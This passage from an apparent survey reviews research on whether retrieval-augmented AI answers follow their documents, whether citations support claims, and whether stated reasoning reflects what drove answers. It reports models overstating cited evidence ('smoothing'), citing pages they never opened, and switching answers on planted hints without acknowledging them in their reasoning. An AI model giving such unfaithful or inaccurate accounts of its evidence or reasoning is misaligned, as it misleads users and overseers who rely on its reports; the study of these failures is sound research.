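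Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' case but would still use self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. A medical system, for example, might present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This seems to conflict with their warning that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two are compatible if the doctor can check the evidence herself, because its value then doesn't depend on whether it influenced the model, but a patient who can't check it lacks this protection.

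The persuasion view would be refuted for a given kind of explanation if adding it led readers who couldn't verify the answers to accept more right ones but no more wrong ones, on tasks where the AI made many natural mistakes. The defenders' view would be refuted if the explanation didn't improve readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d*′) across such tasks. A fair test of citations would also replace supporting pages with irrelevant ones while leaving the answer unchanged. If readers accepted the answer just as often, they would be responding to the presence of links rather than the pages' content.

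The claim about preference training needs a separate test, because explanations could persuade people for reasons unrelated to that training. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after preference training, with raters and reward models that had the relevant documents but limited time to use them. If acceptance of wrong answers did not rise faster than acceptance of right ones, the claim would fail in that setting.

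## Whether supplied documents change the answer, and for the better

Links and explanations mostly affect how a reader receives an answer, but a supplied document is meant to change the answer itself. It can make the answer truer, and it can also make it more faithful, which in this section means that the answer follows the document and adds nothing the document doesn't support. A correct and complete document serves both aims, but the aims conflict when the document is incomplete or false, so a single average over all questions is a poor measure of whether retrieval helped.

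### A document that has what the model lacks

Retrieval helps most clearly on questions a model can't answer alone. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 452 questions from FreshQA, a set whose answers change over time, with and without web pages that people had picked to support the answers. Without the pages, the model declined every question. When the pages contained enough information, it answered 89.1% correctly.

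The model may have declined out of caution about current events rather than ignorance. Mistral 7B, a small open model that declined far less often, gives a second comparison. On Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, it answered 6.6% of questions correctly without documents and 28.8% with them. On HotpotQA, which also often requires linked facts, its accuracy rose from 32% to 46.6%. More than half of the Musique documents lacked the information needed, so these averages understate how much good documents can help.

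Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying the definition requires only the question and the documents, so a system can do it before answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

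Even sufficient documents don't guarantee right answers. In the 63 of those examples with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly 14.3% of the time and GPT-4o 12.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong only 3.2% of the time but declined to answer 11.1% of the time. Some errors in the wider study came from models failing to combine facts or do arithmetic, and better search wouldn't fix those errors.

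### A document that contradicts what the model learned

Researchers measure how far a document can override a model's training by changing the document and keeping the question. Zhang, Peng and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) for 791 questions in a benchmark called PFaithBench. Each question had an accurate context and an altered one that supported a different answer. They instructed the models to answer only from the context. The table gives results for four of the 39 open models, one of them in two settings.

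| Model | Gave the document's answer, accurate context | Gave the document's answer, altered context | Declined, altered context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 83% | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 35% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85% | 42% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 88% | 47% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 90% | 54% | 4% |

No model followed the altered context on more than 55% of questions. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between answers recalled from training and other mistakes, but the models handled the accurate versions well, so knowledge from training probably caused most of the drop.

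*From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that added context updates static facts more easily than facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem for retrieval, because developers often add documents to supply facts that have changed since training.

Whether a model should follow a document that contradicts its training depends on which of the two is wrong. The altered contexts in PFaithBench are false, so a model that resists them may give true answers and still score as unfaithful. The test is useful as a stand-in for cases where the document is right and the training is out of date. A model often can't tell a revised staff handbook from a forged one by the text alone, so whoever builds the system has to decide how far it should trust its documents.

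### A document that doesn't answer the question

Search often returns pages on the right topic that lack the fact in question. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) built 2,400 such cases by having a language model remove the supporting evidence from passages in ten existing datasets. One question is whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used transit in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. The researchers instructed the model being tested to answer "unknown" if the passage lacked the information.

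All 18 models scored lower than they had with the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium dropped the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best score with it was 71.8%.

PFaithBench tests each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context, so a model can't succeed by declining everything. It must answer correctly with the first and decline with the second. The best of the 39 models, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, did this for 64% of pairs. All but a few models answered without enough evidence more often than they declined when they had enough. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut Qwen3.5-9B's rate of unsupported answers from 32% to 17%, but raised Qwen3.6-27B's from 28% to 57%.

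Documents can also make a model less cautious. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. But on the 52 hand-labelled examples where the documents lacked enough information to answer the question, Claude answered wrongly 36.5% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40.4%.

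Declining every question with insufficient context would make answers more faithful but would also discard many true ones. The leading models in the same study answered 35–62% of questions correctly in datasets where the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think that most of these correct answers came from knowledge learned in training, and some from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the context supplied part of the answer. One included the facts that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. The question asked for the original voice of the character in the game's series, so the model had to work out that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

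Zhang and colleagues count a correct answer given without sufficient context as "leakage" of knowledge from training. They found more leakage in larger models in most model families. Whether leakage is a fault depends on the use. Someone who asks a quiz question would rather have the answer, but a lawyer who asks what a case file contains needs to be told when the file doesn't settle the point, even if the model's guess would be right. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model's training and evaluation, includes FaithEval's tests of incomplete and conflicting documents for this reason.

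A system can also give the answer and mark which part came from memory. In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question asking for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. The model cites a document that places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, then adds from memory that the capital is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8. The model is trained to match this confidence to the share of its own sampled passages that contain the correct answer, so eight passages out of ten would give a target of 0.8. The reader learns which part of the answer has no outside source, although the model itself produces both the label and the confidence.

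The system can also fill gaps in its context by searching again, provided it recognises what is missing. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the specifications of a server used in a project. The project files may contain only the server's ID, so the system has to search another database for that ID.

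### A document that is false

One FaithEval test uses about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. With no context, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. When given the invented evidence and told to use only the context, GPT-4o chose the false option 47.5% of the time. People who read a sample of the same material could find the answer it supported 95% of the time.

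Ming and colleagues treat 47.5% as a poor score because a faithful model would nearly always have followed the text. But the figure is too high if the goal is true answers, since the model knew almost all of them and a false passage led it to get close to half wrong. The instruction accounts for some of these errors, so the rate may overstate how easily the model would be misled in ordinary use.

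Models are also unusually hard to mislead about school science, because their training repeats those facts many times. They may be easier to mislead about less familiar facts. For another 1,500 questions, Ming and colleagues wrote passages with fabricated evidence for a new answer. Most models gave the answer in the altered passage about as often as they gave the answer in the original. Cohere's Command R gave the fabricated answer 88% of the time when it saw only the altered passage, and the original answer 81% of the time when it saw only the original passage.

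A second source can help. When two conflicting passages appeared together, with an instruction to answer "conflict" if they disagreed, OpenAI's GPT-4 models gave that answer 89% of the time on average, while Microsoft's Phi-3 models gave it only 6% of the time. But on passages that contained no conflict, the instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. A second source also helps only if the search finds one that hasn't copied the same mistake.

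The commercial models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. PFaithBench includes much newer models, but only open ones with at most 70 billion parameters. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for the leading assistants of late 2026. Better models won't remove the conflict between the two standards, though, because a model that follows every document will also follow false ones.

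Nearly all these tests also use short answers that a program or another model can mark against a key. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests longer answers. It gives a model a document and a request, and other models judge whether the response meets the request and whether the document supports it. Each document comes in only one version, so a high score can't show whether a different document would have changed the response.

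### Instructions and training

The easiest way to make a model rely more on supplied documents is to instruct it to. Every model in FaithEval and PFaithBench received such an instruction, so their failures occurred despite it.

Training can do more, partly because ordinary training may encourage the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers often reward a model for right answers and treat declining as a wrong one. A guess with any chance of being right then earns more on average than "I don't know". Their own scheme rewards the model as follows:

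| Model's response | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Declines | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the context is sufficient with probability *s*, and the model would then answer correctly with probability *p*. The expected rewards are:

- Answering: *sp* − (1 − *s*)
- Declining: (1 − *s*) − *s*

Answering scores higher on average when *s*, the probability that the document is sufficient, is greater than 2 / (3 + *p*). Here *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly when the document is sufficient. If *p* is 80%, the threshold is about 53%. The model therefore scores best by judging whether the document is sufficient rather than whether it knows the answer. The scheme penalises a true answer from memory as heavily as a false one, so it trains the model to be faithful to the document rather than to be correct.

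Training on matched pairs of contexts raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 30% to 61% on pairs of multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, and from 40% to 75% on single-fact questions. The training pairs came from the same process as the test pairs, which probably helped. But success also rose from 19% to 42% on questions with altered facts, which the training hadn't included.

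The pairing was essential. In one run, the sufficient contexts all came from multi-hop questions and the insufficient ones all came from single-fact questions. The model seems to have learned to answer or decline based on the type of question. It answered 63% of the multi-hop questions it should have declined, and declined 62% of the single-fact questions it could have answered. With the sources swapped, it declined 96% of answerable multi-hop questions. A larger share of answering examples also produced more unsupported answers, while a larger share of declining examples made the models decline too often.

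An earlier, simpler attempt to teach a model to decline questions had failed. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. After training, the model declined 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Context-aware decoding

Developers can also strengthen a document's effect without retraining the model. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the document, then compares the scores that each run gives to every possible next token. These raw scores, called logits, are what the model converts into probabilities. The rule is:

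score = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

The number α sets the strength, and a value of zero gives ordinary decoding. In this example, α is 0.5. The old answer comes from training, and the new one comes from the document.

| Answer | Logit without context | Logit with context | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.75 |
| New | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |

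With ordinary decoding, the model keeps the old answer, which scores 2.5 against 2.0 for the new one, even though the document has raised the new answer's score and lowered the old one's. With the combined scores, the model switches to the new answer, which scores 3.0 against 1.75 for the old one. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the new answer would rise from 38% to 78%.

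The reason is easier to see if the rule is rearranged:

score = logit with context + α × (logit with context − logit without context)

The expression in brackets is the change the document caused. The document raised the new answer's score by 2 and lowered the old one's by 1.5, and the rule adds half of each change again. In this example, any α above 1/7 switches the answer.

The formula works the same way whether or not the document is true. If "Berlin" is the old answer and "Bonn" comes from a false document, the same numbers turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without the rule, the model would have answered "Berlin" despite the document. A document with too little information to answer the question may also raise the score of a name simply by mentioning it, and the rule will amplify that increase too.

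The method suits a system whose operator can vouch for the documents, such as a company assistant that reads only the current handbook, but it is riskier on the open web. It takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary decoding. It also requires access to the model's logits, so users of a closed assistant generally can't apply it themselves.

### Predicting which answers to trust

A system can estimate whether an answer is good enough to show without changing how the model answers. Joren and colleagues tried this with two signals, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the context is sufficient and the model's confidence. A simple statistical model combined them to predict whether the answer would be wrong, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer questions answered but higher accuracy on those that are.

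The combination improved accuracy on answered HotpotQA questions, compared with using confidence alone, by more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest settings and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on Musique. Unlike a rule that declines whenever the context is insufficient, the combination allows answers from memory that are likely to be right.

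*Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) defines a task in which a system answers a question and predicts whether its answer is faithful to the retrieved passages. An application can use the prediction to decide when to fall back on another strategy. The paper adapts precision and recall to this task and reports that improvements on these measures also improve the applications that use the predictions. The prediction can't protect a reader from a false passage, because an answer can be faithful to the passage and still be wrong.

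### Agreement with a document doesn't prove use

An answer can also match a document that the model ignored, if the model recalled the same fact from training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that this is common, because the collections that systems search often overlap with the models' training data. A check that compares only the answer with the document will pass the answer whether or not the model used the document. If someone later corrects the document, a model that ignores it will keep giving the old answer.

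Yu and colleagues looked for a trace of the difference inside the model, with a method they call Computational Reality Monitoring:

1. Run the model on the same task with and without a passage.
2. At several layers, subtract the model's internal state in one run from its state in the other.
3. Reduce each difference to a single number that measures how far the state moved in a chosen direction.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the passage was in the model's training data.

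The test covered nine models, with 250 short Wikipedia passages for each. The score, AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored between 0.71 and 0.95. Older methods, which use only the probability the model assigns to the passage, scored at most 0.60. Comparing the two runs' outputs instead of their internal states also did little better than guessing.

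The classifier may partly have been separating older text from newer text, rather than text the models had trained on from text they hadn't. The "training" passages came from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but the models date from 2024 and may well have trained on both. Matching the passages by topic changed the scores by no more than 0.06, which is evidence against topic as the explanation but doesn't rule out age. On another Wikipedia benchmark, the method scored no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's two groups of passages coming from different sources, but the method did well on a set of books that they also describe as split by domain.

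Even if the classifier works as intended, it identifies passages the model has seen before, which does not show that the model recalled its answer. A model can answer by reading a passage that was in its training data, and an unseen passage can resemble something it remembers. Yu and colleagues therefore state that their method does not certify whether any individual answer came from the document or from memory. The absence of a signal also does not show that a model is using its documents reliably. The method does not establish whether earlier exposure causes the internal differences or only accompanies their cause.

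ContextCite deletes the document, but altering it is a more direct test. If the answer changes when a fact in the document changes, as it did for some questions in FaithEval and PFaithBench, the altered document must have influenced it. The original answer could still have come from the model's training, because a model could rely on its training when the document agrees with it and on the document only when the two conflict.

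## Whether cited pages support the claims attached to them

A model can follow its documents closely and still cite the wrong one for a sentence. A reader who wants to check an answer needs the cited page to support the claim attached to it. In this section, "faithful" means only that the page does so. A page can pass every test described here without having influenced the model.

### Citation recall and precision

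Auditors split an answer into claims, often one per sentence. They fetch each cited page and ask a person or a language model whether the page backs the claim. Two scores summarise the results:

- Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation
- Citation precision = citations that help to support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose an assistant makes five claims about Berlin and cites four pages. Page A is an encyclopaedia article, B gives Berlin's population, C is a tourist guide, and D gives Hamburg's population.

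| Claim | Cited pages | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Berlin is the capital of Germany | A | Yes |
| 2. It became the capital of reunified Germany in 1990 | A, C | A does, C doesn't |
| 3. The Reichstag building opened in 1894 | C | No, C describes the building but gives no date |
| 4. Berlin lies on the river Spree | None | No |
| 5. Berlin has about twice as many people as Hamburg | B, D | Yes, but only together |

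The citations fully support claims 1, 2 and 5, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations help support their claim, so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

Small changes to the rules affect both scores. If the auditor requires each page to support the whole claim by itself, both population pages fail, because the comparison needs both numbers. Recall then drops to 40% and precision to 33%. An auditor who thinks claim 4, about the Spree, needs no citation would exclude it, which raises the original recall to 75%.

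ALCE, a 2023 benchmark that automated these scores, handles the population pages with a removal test. A citation counts as useless if it doesn't support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim without it. The tourist guide beside claim 2 fails this test, but the population pages pass. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is looser on precision and accepts any page that supports some key points of the claim. For recall, its judge gives an uncited sentence zero if the sentence needs a source.

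### Errors of automatic judges

Checking citations by hand is slow, and most recent audits use a language model instead. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one for the roughly 80,000 judgements of support they needed in *DeepTRACE*. When they compared its judgements with human labels on 100 of these tasks, the correlation was 0.62, which they call moderate agreement.

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) classifies the errors of six models that judged medical answers against retrieved passages. Depending on the model, the judge ignored a relevant passage in 3–21% of cases, misread clinical terms in 1–16%, and wrongly treated evidence as refuting a claim in 6–22%.

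A judge can also mark supported claims as unsupported if it isn't given all the sources the model used. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), the original faithfulness score compared health summaries only with the patient's record. The model had also received plain-language definitions of medical terms, and when it used them correctly, the score counted the explanations as unsupported.

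These errors can shift a result by a lot. If a judge wrongly rejects some good citations and wrongly accepts some bad ones, then:

measured support = true support × (1 − wrong rejections) + (1 − true support) × wrong acceptances

If cited pages truly support 80% of the claims, and the judge wrongly rejects 15% of the supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of the unsupported ones, the audit would report 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 70% support. Such errors don't change how two systems rank if the judge makes them equally often for both, but the reported percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

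### AI search engines in 2023 and 2025

The usual baseline is *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), in which Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the answers' sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

DeepTRACE put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported results as of August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135. Its "citation accuracy" is precision, with each page tested separately. Its "citation thoroughness" differs from recall:

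citation thoroughness = accurate citations ÷ all pairs of a statement and a listed page that supports it

In the Berlin example, suppose that page A also mentions the Spree and page D also mentions that Berlin is the capital. There are now four supporting pairs, and the assistant cited two of them, so thoroughness is 50%. Low thoroughness is less serious than low recall, because a reader needs only one supporting page for each claim.

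| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

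The abstract gives the range of citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4%. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. Perplexity's row is hard to believe, because if 97.5% of its relevant statements were supported by no listed page, most of its accurate citations must have been attached to statements the audit classed as irrelevant to the question.

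The difference between GPT-5 deep research and the rest is too large to come from such slips alone, and it shows that a 2025 product could cite well. The two audits don't establish a trend, because they used different questions, rules and judges.

### Links that open and pages that don't back the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a cited link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supported the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Software paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. A language model judged topic and support, and gave zero for support if the facts were contradicted, absent or uncertain.

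| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39–77% supported the claim. Someone who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore usually see what looks like a good source, and will have to search for the particular fact to find the problem.

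The design may have made support look worse than it was. The judge of relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't state how much of each page the judge of support received. If the limit was the same, claims that rested on a later passage would have been judged unsupported. Relevance scores would have dropped much less, because the opening of a page normally shows its topic.

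The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so a model that cites once per paragraph would lose points for sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover. The sample size is also uncertain. The paper reports 130 queries, but its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are multiples of one-thirtieth, which 130 queries can't produce.

### More searching, less support

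Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for a report. The table gives the share of citations whose page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

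Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 from the fewest calls to the most. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in its context more often mixes up which page contained which fact.

The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage covers. A report made with only two tool calls can't contain many, and 78.6% would match 11 out of 14. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. GPT-5.4's decline also happened mostly in two drops, at the start and the end, and its rate fell only nine points between 10 and 100 calls. Claude's steadier decline is better evidence for the effect, though it could also have happened because longer investigations produce more detailed claims, which are harder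 to support.

### Models released since mid-2026

Two newer audits include models from the second half of 2026. Neither repeats the earlier tests exactly, but both suggest that the remaining weakness is in the details of claims.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a judge that was given only the question, the claim and its quotations rated how much of the claim the quotations supported.

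Most models can now easily copy exact quotations from their sources. Claude Opus 5 attached one to 98.0% of its claims. Its quotations at least partly supported 97.7% of the claims but fully supported only 37.1%. Kimi K3's figures for partial and full support were similar, at 97.3% and 33.1%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 73.5% for full support. A sentence that names a drug, a dose and a group of patients is not fully supported if the quotation leaves out the patients. Models that put more into a sentence have more to support, but Zhang and colleagues found that length explains only part of the gap.

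A cited page can also support a claim while other pages cited in the same report undermine it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett called this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) and measured it in the main conclusions of reports from seven systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched all the cited pages for supporting evidence and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially misleading.

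One report claimed that a family of image models is "less prone to overfitting" (memorising training examples). The pages it cited showed that these models can be more prone to overfitting when data is scarce. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

The judge may be too strict. A person who rescored a sample gave the conclusion at least a 3 in only 62% of the cases the judge had flagged. The true rates could therefore be well below those figures, although the judge will also have missed some overstatements.

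Citations can fail to support claims partly because the systems often don't open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily omit the sentence that qualifies a finding.

### Why audits disagree

Three models appear both in Onweller and colleagues' audit and in Zhang and colleagues', and the two audits rank them in opposite orders.

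| Model | Citations whose page supports the claim (Onweller and colleagues) | Claims that exact quotations fully support (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 78.3% |

Both results can be right because the tasks differ. On the open web, a model has to pick a suitable page from millions. In the clinical test, every model received the same few sections of a guideline, so choosing a source was easy. The hard part for most models was quoting enough of the source to cover the whole claim. Three small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, also struggled to attach exact quotations. Claude Haiku 4.5 left a quarter of its claims without a citation, and 31% of the quotations it attached failed the check for exact wording.

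The studies also use different denominators. Onweller and colleagues divide by the number of citations, so a claim with no citation may not be counted, while Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of claims, so an uncited claim counts as a failure. The threshold for support can matter even more. Claude Opus 5's score depends almost entirely on whether partial support is enough.

Audits also differ in which pages they check for support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims unsupported by a cited page were supported by a page the system had retrieved but not cited. An audit that checks only cited pages counts these claims as failures, which they are for a reader. But they are less worrying than claims that no retrieved page supported, which the same study found to be less factual.

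### Invented references and dead links

A low support score also doesn't show what went wrong. The best-known failure is citing a source that doesn't exist. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the court penalised a lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Search has made such inventions much rarer, but hasn't eliminated them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web addresses from ten systems with models from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't open. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked for each address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. They counted addresses with no copy as invented, and these made up 3–13% of each system's links.

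This method can mistake a real page for an invention because the archive is incomplete, but the results are still informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of apparent inventions, at 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its broken links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests it found them through a real search.

A working link to the wrong page is more misleading than a dead link, and it was by far the more common failure in Onweller and colleagues' results. A dead link stops a reader from checking a claim, but the claim may have had good support when the model wrote it.

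### Real evidence about the wrong subject

A cited page can contain the exact finding that the answer reports, but about a different subject. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies this problem in medicine. A user asks about one drug, the search returns a trial of another, and the answer presents the trial's results as evidence about the first drug. Ordinary checks for hallucinations and citations pass the answer because the document and the results are real.

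Splitting an answer into claims can hide mistakes. For example, an answer to a question about one drug might cite a trial of another. "The trial reported fewer relapses" may be true of the cited trial, and a judge that sees only this sentence and the page cannot tell that the trial tested the wrong drug.

In tests designed to provoke the error, the highest error rates for 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%. Models with extra medical training were no safer, and some reached nearly 87%. In a working system, the rate was 7.8% across 740 pairs of drugs and diseases, and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. The working system's figures are a better guide to ordinary use, though they cover only one system.

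When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped borrowing results from the wrong drug but made things up. Better document filtering would therefore not be enough unless the model also learned to report that it had found nothing. A separate check on whether the evidence concerned the right drug caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its test of medical record systems, passing a claim only if the evidence concerns the right patient, the right visit and a consistent time.

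A cited page may need a warning even when it supports the claim. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product and cites a review by someone the seller pays. The review supports the recommendation, but the reader would judge it differently if the answer mentioned the payment. They propose recording such relationships separately from whether the page supports the claim, but haven't yet measured how often answers leave them out.

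### Correcting citations after writing

Broken links are the easiest problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address opens and whether the archive has a copy, and let them replace bad links before finishing. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it, but in a sample of these, nearly nine in ten were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected.

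Finding a better source is harder than finding a working one. For example, the commercial checker CiteFix had a reported relative gain of only about 15%. CiteGuard, a 2025 system, searches for evidence while it checks a scientific citation. According to Onweller and colleagues, it identified the right paper to cite with 68% accuracy on a test where earlier language models had scored 4–18%.

Correcting citations works best when the model already has the right passage. Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that each model had read for quotations that would fully support its claims. This raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.1% to 88.4% for Kimi K3. The models had therefore been given most of the missing support but had quoted too little of it. A second search is unlikely to recover as much on the open web, where the results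 may not include the needed page.

A new quotation doesn't fix an overstated claim. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two systems the full text of the pages they had cited, told them to match each conclusion to the strength of the evidence, and had them write their reports again. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Providing only the instructions or only the full text helped much less. One original report said that an AI system should protect what it has learned only by "soft" methods, never by freezing parts of the network. The new version listed freezing among the options, as the cited papers did.

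## Whether stated reasons report what produced the answer

A page that supports a claim is useful to a reader even if the model never relied on it, but a stated reason that played no part in the answer misleads anyone who wants to know how the model decided. In this section, "faithful" means that a stated reason matches what determined the answer. Researchers test this by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation accounts for the change.

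### Planting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions that were slanted towards a particular answer, for instance by attributing that answer to an authority. The slant changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a recent version of the test:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
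3. Count the hint as having changed the answer only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. For those cases, check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The test produces two rates:

- Influence rate = answers that switched to the hinted option ÷ all hinted questions
- Admission rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose two models each answer 200 hinted questions.

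| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that switched to the hinted option | 80 | 20 |
| Switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint | 60 | 5 |
| Influence rate | 40% | 10% |
| Admission rate | 75% | 25% |
| Unacknowledged switches, as a share of all questions | 10% | 7.5% |

Model B has a much lower admission rate, but its 200 traces contain fewer unacknowledged switches because hints rarely change its answers. Headlines usually give only the admission rate.

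### Cutting and corrupting the trace

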